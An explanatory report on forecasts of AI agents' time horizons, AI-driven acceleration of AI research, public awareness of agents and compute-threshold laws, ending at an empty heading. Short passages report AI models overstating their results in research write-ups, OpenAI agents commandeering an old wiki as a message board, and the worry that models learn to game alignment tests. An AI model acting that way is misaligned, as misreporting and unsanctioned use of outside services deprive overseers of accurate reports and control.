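A constant doubling time is an assumption, and small departures from it add up. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. All future doublings would then take 3.6/0.1 = 36 months in total, so the horizon would pass every finite length within three years. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, ten doublings would take nearly five years. A few years of noisy measurements can hardly rule out either pattern.

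In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a reason to expect the trend to bend upward. Several people can't usefully share the fixing of one small bug, but they can divide a month-long project. Most year-long software projects may be little more than collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that could consistently finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague of hers has proposed rating tasks by how long a team of people would need, since one person's time may exaggerate the difficulty of a long project.

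Forecasts also differ because they concern different tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a 50% horizon of years to decades for the end of 2026. That is at least 50 times the November figure from METR's suite, but it applies only to software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas.

### What happens if compute growth slows?

Extending a line through time assumes that everything behind the trend keeps growing as before. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put compute into the forecast explicitly. In their model the horizon Y depends on effective compute, AC, where C is training compute and A stands for better methods. They took the straight trends from 2019 to 2025 as evidence of a power law:

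$$Y \propto (AC)^{\gamma}$$

They then assumed that better methods come from experiments, and that compute limits the number of experiments more than researchers' time does. If compute for experiments and compute for training grow together, the growth rate of A is proportional to the growth rate of compute. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to it too:

$$\text{growth rate of horizon} = c \times \text{growth rate of compute}$$

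The constant c comes from past data, and the growth rates are logarithmic. Suppose horizons grow tenfold a year while training compute grows fivefold. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, the current pace for AI chip sales, its logarithmic rate would be 57% of its earlier value (ln 2.5/ln 5). The logarithmic rate for horizons would fall by the same proportion, so horizons would grow 3.7-fold a year and double every 6.3 months.

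Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and delayed the date for 80% success by seven years. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

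To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers kept their methods nearly constant across sizes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. However, the horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and most of the horizons were converted from other benchmark scores. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

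Horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month doubling time used in the forecast. This fits the rule only if compute for research also grew faster. As the paper notes, the rule also assumes that methods cannot improve quickly while compute grows slowly, but they could if AI does enough of the research.

### Money, power and chips

Spending on data centres is still rising fast. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), up from about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). If their spending kept growing at that rate, 1.8-fold a year, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029. The boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech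 has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026).

Revenue could keep the money flowing for longer. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July, which superforecasters had not expected even by December. (Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events.)

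Data centres also need land and electricity, and local opposition is growing. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and pollution. Developers can build elsewhere, so the votes are better evidence of delays and higher costs than of a firm limit.

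Chips may limit growth sooner, because leading developers can't keep increasing their share of the supply forever. Based on the evidence about money, power and chips, compute growth will probably slow within a few years, but the exact year is uncertain. Investment has surprised forecasters before. One member of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in August 2026 that he had become more optimistic about AI investment since the group last updated its compute figures the previous December.

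### Models of automated research

If AI can do AI research, forecasts need a feedback loop, in which better models speed up the research that produces better models. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, has one of the simplest:

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \frac{1}{1 + (E/CS)^{v}}$$

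S is software efficiency, S′ is how fast it improves, L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. AI can do a share f of research tasks, and E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half. L is divided by 1 − f because people work only on the tasks AI can't do. When AI does 90% of the tasks, for example, each remaining task gets ten times as much human attention. The higher β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. The constants α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute.

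Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year, and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. In the median simulation, AI does 99% of AI research in 2032. Research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations.

The results depend most on β and on v, which sets how quickly automation rises with capability. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. The table shows what that range implies for going from 50% to 99% automation if effective compute kept growing at its initial rate of 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6).

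| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2.5 | 100,000-fold | 4.5 years |
| 4.2 | 240 million-fold | 7.5 years |

Nobody has measured v. Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses and notes that the model probably can't be tested on earlier data, because AI automated so little research before 2025. Some of his assumptions are deliberately cautious, such as that AI never automates every task. He still concludes that any reasonable model gives superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people slow it on purpose. That is a strong conclusion for a model with two inputs this uncertain, although both would have to be unfavourable to push the date beyond 2036.

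Kwa's model simplifies a 33-parameter model that the AI Futures Project introduced in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The larger model first forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then models the effects of AI's research taste, its skill in choosing what to try. The first version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. According to Kwa, changing the single parameter that sets whether horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

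In August 2026 the group added two other ways to estimate the required compute, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It gave uplift the most weight. In a simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, estimated that uplift was 2 and that uplift minus one doubled every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives a date of about May 2028.

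The forecast's main weakness is its starting value. Starting from Kokotajlo's lower bound for uplift, 1.04, would more than double the wait, to 44 months. Starting from the fourfold uplift in an Anthropic staff survey, and using the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derived from such surveys, would cut it to nine months. The surveys are poor evidence of growth because the earlier figure was a median for 30 heavy users and the later one was a geometric mean. Controlled trials have problems too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls METR's own randomised trial of programmers unreliable, partly because some programmers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, when they expected AI to speed up the work.

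All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low, and Cotra's shows how hard they are to get right even a year ahead. On 14 January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, which she raised slightly in case growth had sped up. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least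 some of the time. By March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

The reported figure for November, about 40 hours, is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. It is too uncertain to show that either forecast has failed. But she gave too much weight to the old trend in January and may have given too much to one new model in March.

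The table compares other dated forecasts with what happened. Most come from Todd, who reviewed his own and other people's forecasts.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Most forecasters: 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
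| *AI 2027*: annual revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Pimpale and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% in November 2025 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

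Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but events they expected within six months often happened within 18. He attributes his own errors partly to not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He chose numbers between that trend and the slower one before it, and the faster trend continued.

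Not every forecast about AI was too low. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. His comparison mostly covers benchmarks and revenue, where progress has been fast. One of his own forecasts, $225 billion of revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. Published in April 2025, it described AI taking over coding and then research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to 75% in July, and in August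 the group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

Those figures depend on how one averages. In the February grading, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, or a median of 84%. The authors were also grading their own work. They list clear misses, including predictions that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects, which doesn't seem to have happened, and that public attention would grow, which their chosen survey did not show. The speed-up from AI inside companies was also far below the scenario's, which they now think is partly because it started smaller than they had assumed. Naam calculates that the 80% horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times those in OpenAI's and Google's data on real work, although the two kinds of horizon aren't directly comparable.

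AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed a lot. Its December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the group moved its forecasts earlier again because of a METR report on Anthropic.

### Is AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic?

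METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that improvement in Anthropic's index scores has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes more broadly that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3.

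Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says that the last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Outsiders also see less of the acceleration because some models are internal. Mowshowitz notes that including those models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

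METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to protect information that could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. Public evidence supports the acceleration fairly well, but readers largely have to trust METR's judgment that AI caused it.

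If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Methods are only one source of progress, and compute is the other. If methods provided a share s of the original progress and compute growth stays the same, then speeding up total progress by a factor x requires methods to improve faster by a factor

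$$m = 1 + \frac{x-1}{s}$$

If better methods account for half of progress (s = ½), they must improve three times as fast (m = 3) to double the rate of total progress. Researchers also need compute to test ideas, so their labour is only one input to better methods. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by m², or ninefold. The next table applies the same steps to METR's full range.

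| Speed-up in total progress | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, estimates 4 to 9 times, then raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic employees report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with her estimate. But the calculation turns a modest uncertainty about progress into a tenfold uncertainty about labour, and the employees' figure is an informal self-report.

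### How far does the Anthropic result carry?

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) treat METR's result as their most important new evidence. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They roughly mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

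They reached that date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's own chart of automated tasks gives late 2027. Self-reported speed-ups give mid-2028. When they keep only the simulations in the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median is February 2027. This last estimate deserves caution because the model gave that speed-up less than a 4% chance. The model's structure may therefore be wrong, and keeping only the few runs that match would not fix it. Lifland and colleagues examine why the model was wrong but reach no firm conclusion.

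In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) has second thoughts about METR's findings, which he had largely endorsed. He thinks growth in compute for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration, and METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule this out. If he is right, the result fits the rule of Whitfill and colleagues better, and a chip shortage could end the acceleration. He also argues that the assessment covers only the automation of AI research. Superintelligence might still require data from other fields that AI researchers can't produce, and METR's evidence doesn't address that step.

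METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Tadepalli's explanation is therefore still possible. A forecast for 2027 based mainly on one company's redacted data should have a wide range.

Google DeepMind has made mixed statements about how much AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. In an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

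Both statements could be true. If improvements keep getting harder to find, AI's help may be keeping the rate steady. Google also released several models between the two statements. The October report is stronger evidence because it included measurements and Kavukcuoglu's remark did not.

### Can agents do research on their own?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans, which the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

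In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These failures are consistent with METR's findings at Anthropic. A company can speed up its research a great deal if people choose the ideas and agents build and run the experiments, and the agents in the July study could do that engineering. The failures are only weak evidence against forecasts in which agents soon replace the people too, because the experiments covered one method and two questions. Results like these also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI tried two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. Those models already knew of the human method, so we can't tell from their scores whether they could have invented it.

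## Does the public know what current agents can do?

The public probably doesn't know very well what current agents can do, though most of the evidence is indirect. Nearly all Americans have heard of AI and about half use chatbots, but the main polls of 2025 and 2026 rarely asked about agents or compared people's beliefs with measured results. Delays in information are easier to show. News about models and about public opinion often comes out three or four months after the fact, and the longest time horizon can double in that time.

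Hearing of agents, using one, knowing what they can do and worrying about how fast they are improving are four different things. For example, someone who uses a chatbot every day may not know what an agent is, and people may worry about AI even if they have never used it.

### Awareness, use and worry

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted from 17 to 23 February. Of these, 48% had heard or read "a lot" about AI and another 48% "a little". Pew also asked which technology first came to mind when people thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. Agents were not among the categories that reached 3%.

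People don't feel better informed about AI than they did a year earlier. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 45% of adults said in March that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% in April 2025. Over roughly the same period, METR's longest measured time horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 12.

AI use is growing quickly, but polls give conflicting figures for how common it is. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults in Pew's February survey ever used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) reports that 52% used one every week in the same month. These figures can't both be right, because the share who ever used chatbots must include weekly users. Workplace figures differ too. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February and found that 50%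 used AI at work, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), while Pew found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work tasks. "AI" covers more than chatbots, which may explain part of that gap.

None of these figures measures how many people have used an agent. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a survey of 2,015 adults conducted from 9 to 11 October, defined "AI service" for respondents as consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude. That definition covers both asking for a recipe and handing over a day's programming.

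Worry about the pace of AI is widespread and has been fairly stable. In Pew's February survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. YouGov (2026) found that 71% said "too fast" in May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. But these polls don't measure what people think AI can do. People may find the pace too fast because agents are powerful or because companies are selling products that don't work.

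In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of respondents said in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected. This question comes closer to measuring what the public knows, because these respondents were reporting that their own expectations had been behind, although they may have caught up since.

### What people think AI can do

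In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey online by August 2025, YouGov asked how capable AI was "now" compared with people who do each of ten activities professionally. The table combines the "much" and "somewhat" answers for four of them.

| Activity | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
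| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 17% |
| Providing customer service | 15% | 22% | 50% | 12% |

These answers are hard to mark right or wrong. The best agents of mid-2025 were quick and fairly reliable on 15-minute programming tasks but would nearly always have failed on a week-long project, so people who answered "better" and people who answered "worse" could both be right about the software they had in mind.

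A year later, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reported a poll of 1,110 adult citizens from 16 to 20 July 2026. Of these, 33% said AI could think better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. On complex reasoning, 33% put AI ahead of people and 28% put it behind. On creativity, 25% put it ahead and 37% behind.

Respondents who rated AI's thinking above the average computer programmer's outnumbered those who rated it below by two percentage points. The 2025 poll had the same balance on a question about creating software. The two questions differ too much to show a trend, but the longest time horizon METR had measured rose at least threefold between the polls. If public opinion followed the measurements closely, the balance would probably have changed more.

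Pollsters may also be behind on what AI can do. On 21 November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* asked whether AI would be able to solve problems "that the best human mathematicians can't", although OpenAI had published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem two months earlier.

### Checking beliefs against a known answer

A proper test would describe a task, ask people whether the best current agents can do it, and compare their answers with measured success rates. The nearest evidence is cruder polling from 2024, in which Public First found that Americans thought AI models were best at maths and weakest at sounding sympathetic. Public First took this as a sign that people were unsure of the models' strengths. A parallel UK survey, published through the Center for Data Innovation (2024), had the same result. Language models of the time wrote sympathetic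 messages fluently and often got sums wrong, so people were overestimating their maths and underestimating their ability to sound sympathetic. By late 2026 AI was very good at maths, so people could be right about that strength without having learned anything new since 2024.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) tested knowledge of how AI fails. It surveyed 960 US participants, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, using 24 invented scenarios that each illustrated a type of failure. The study concludes that people can use AI competently and still be unaware of harmful ways in which companies develop it. This gap in knowledge concerns AI's risks more than its abilities.

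Pew has also compared the public with experts, surveying more than 5,000 adults and about 1,000 AI specialists. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Pew's Eileen Yam, says the public holds many beliefs that are almost absent in Silicon Valley. The disagreement he describes is mostly about whether AI will benefit people, and the experts could be the ones who are wrong about that. Forecasts allow a fairer comparison because they can be checked against what happened. Todd found that the public's forecasts had underestimated progress more than those of AI experts.

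### Where the delay comes from

Most people judge AI by chatbots. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults had used ChatGPT and 6% had used Claude, and the most common purpose was searching for information. If a chatbot already answered someone's questions well in 2025, they may notice little difference in a newer model, because most of the improvement is on tasks they never try. In YouGov's July poll, people who used AI a lot were more likely than others to rate it above humans at every kind of reasoning. Using AI may correct people's underestimates of it, or people who think highly of AI may use it more.

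Using an agent also takes more effort and money than asking a question, because someone has to connect it to files and tools and pay for the tokens. An OpenAI researcher who uses hundreds of dollars of inference a day sees very different capabilities from those a person sees with a free chatbot.

Developers also know about their strongest models before anyone else does. Google DeepMind's Cogentic ran on an internal version of Gemini 4. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, who campaign against building superhuman AI, recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) how Anthropic found unusual hacking ability in Claude Mythos and announced a defensive project the following month. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.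 The models were nearly four months old when METR published the review.

News of incidents can take as long to reach the public. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this long before the public did. Surveys also have delays. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* for the second quarter of 2026 used data from November 2025.

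| Event | When it happened | When it was public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability found in Mythos | by March 2026 | April 2026 | Yudkowsky and colleagues |
| Agents active on the wiki | May 2026 | early September 2026 | Moody |
| Models in METR's review | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | METR |
| Pew's survey | February 2026 | June 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| NORC's survey | November 2025 | April to June 2026 | NORC |

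At one doubling every 3.6 months, the delays for METR's review and Pew's survey each lasted about one doubling. Research papers go out of date in the same way. METR still features its trial of programmers on its home page, but the paper's title includes "Early-2025 AI", so readers can at least see which generation of tools the result applies to.

What companies publish can differ in emphasis from what they know. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa considers this difference the real story. The public wording wasn't false, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too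 high than too low, but "just below two" would have been more informative.

### Misreading the graph in both directions

METR's chart, which reaches many people through the press, tracks the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. As Lewis's argument implies, an agent that can complete tasks twice as long isn't twice as capable. But Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report from 25 February, says AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months.

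The same article also makes agents look weaker than they are. It says a business run by an AI that completes a task half the time "wouldn't last very long". That would be true if the business gave the agent only tasks as long as its horizon, the length at which it fails half the time. Every agent has such a length, however capable it is. In METR's figures that month, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 80% of tasks of about an hour. The business could give it those, or longer ones whose results are easy to check.

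The choice of axis can mislead people too. On a linear axis that reaches 12 hours, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes is at 0.5% of the height and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour is at 8%. Progress therefore looks negligible before 2025 and explosive since then. A technology entrepreneur quoted by Sky News summed up this impression as "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything". A logarithmic axis shows steady growth in the early years.

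Even careful explanations go out of date. Fox wrote *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a guide for policymakers, when Opus 4.6 held the record. The guide explains the method well and warns against taking single values literally, but it also says that agents would complete week-long tasks in 2028 on the current trend. With a seven-month doubling time, that date is right for a 168-hour week, but a 40-hour working week gives early 2027. Reports of week-long tasks came sooner, in November 2026. A policymaker who read "week" as "working week" would have expected the change more than a year too late.

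### The case that AI is oversold

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, think the public is being misled in the other direction. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (2026), the Japanese edition of an essay that MIT Technology Review published in September, they argue that companies exaggerated the summer's hacking incidents and mathematical breakthroughs and that the press repeated the companies' claims. They write that specialists who looked closely found that the hacking resulted from poor security and that the mathematics was less original than it seemed. They also object to the phrase "rogue model" because it makes a product sound powerful and shifts responsibility for the damage from the company to the product.

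The point about responsibility is persuasive and doesn't depend on how capable agents are. Moody takes the incidents seriously but still says that calling software "rogue" unhelpfully treats it as a person. The security argument is weaker as evidence about ability, because an agent still has to find and exploit a weakness. Some mathematical results deserved the criticism, but it is hard to apply to the Navier–Stokes problem or to Cogentic's computer-checked proof, which appeared after the essay.

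People can both overestimate and underestimate AI agents because they tend to assume, wrongly, that whatever is hard for a person is hard for a machine. By 2026, AI had solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, but leading models still produced cluttered charts and rarely finished long office tasks. People who hear about the mathematical results may therefore expect too much from an agent at the office, while those who have watched one make mistakes in a spreadsheet may not believe the results.

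### Proposals for informing people better

Chris Painter, METR's president, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026)). METR also has a proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop advanced AI. That proposal is narrower than explaining what agents can do in general, though judging the risk partly depends on evidence about their abilities.

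Several of METR's other publications discuss how such information could reach people. In June 2025, METR set out what companies should share about the risks of their models. In July 2026, it outlined which questions outside investigators of an incident should answer, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. When a company removes material from one of METR's reviews, METR can now disclose the removal and whether any conclusion depended significantly on the missing material. Readers then know how much they have to rely on METR's judgment, though they still can't check it.

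Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that relying on judgments that outsiders can't examine is a problem in itself, because safety standards can't develop that way. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that a model learned to game them.

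The AI Futures Project would go much further. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes its proposal for "total research transparency", under which everyone could see almost anything that one AI researcher could see, and anyone could run the same experiments. This is part of a proposed agreement between the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. Such transparency would remove most of the delay between a discovery and its disclosure, but it would also give dangerous methods to anyone who wanted them. An earlier post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, made a more limited proposal because openness sometimes conflicts with security. Companies would disclose dangerous capabilities and their policies for handling them, even for models they have not released.

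More disclosure would also require more people to examine it. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar groups are struggling to build benchmarks fast enough and to read all the safety claims developers make. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million, which should help.

These proposals would mainly help specialists, officials and journalists. Epoch AI could find out fairly cheaply whether the knowledge spreads beyond these groups by adding a few questions with known answers to the monthly survey it began in October. For example, it could ask whether the best agents can usually fix a software bug that takes a programmer an hour.

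## Do laws and safety standards keep up with agents?

Laws on advanced AI only partly keep up with agents. The main ones in Europe and the United States identify powerful models by their training compute, and none of them counts the compute an agent uses on a task. They also come into force months or years after legislators agree on them, while agents keep improving. This delay matters less for a duty to publish a report on every new model than for a rule based on a fixed number or a single test result, which can be out of date within a year.

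### What the laws count

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. Legislators used these thresholds because they wanted to cover only a handful of the most capable models, and more training compute had long meant more capability. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission adds that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

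Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duties depend partly on how much compute was used to train the model. Above 10²³ FLOP, the Commission generally treats a model that can produce language as "general-purpose", so its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

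California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, meaning risks that one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

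Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, in March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act's definition of a frontier model comes almost word for word from California's law. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents.

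| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with enforcement since August | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Counts RL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counts the developer's later training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counts running the finished model | No | No | No |
| Can cover a model below the threshold | Yes, if the Commission designates it | No | No |

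Both state laws explicitly mention RL. The EU counts cumulative training compute, and Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, takes this to include inference during training, such as a model's attempts at tasks in RL. Counting RL matters now that some developers spend about as much compute on it as on pretraining. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and the same amount of RL exceeds the American threshold, although neither stage would reach it alone.

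The laws differ more on models derived from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The EU adds the large model's compute to the small model's total (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). New York's original act also covered distilled models, but the amended act dropped that clause. The difference matters for agents because a small distilled model is cheap to run for a long time. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the EU's duties for providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

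### A hundred times the token budget

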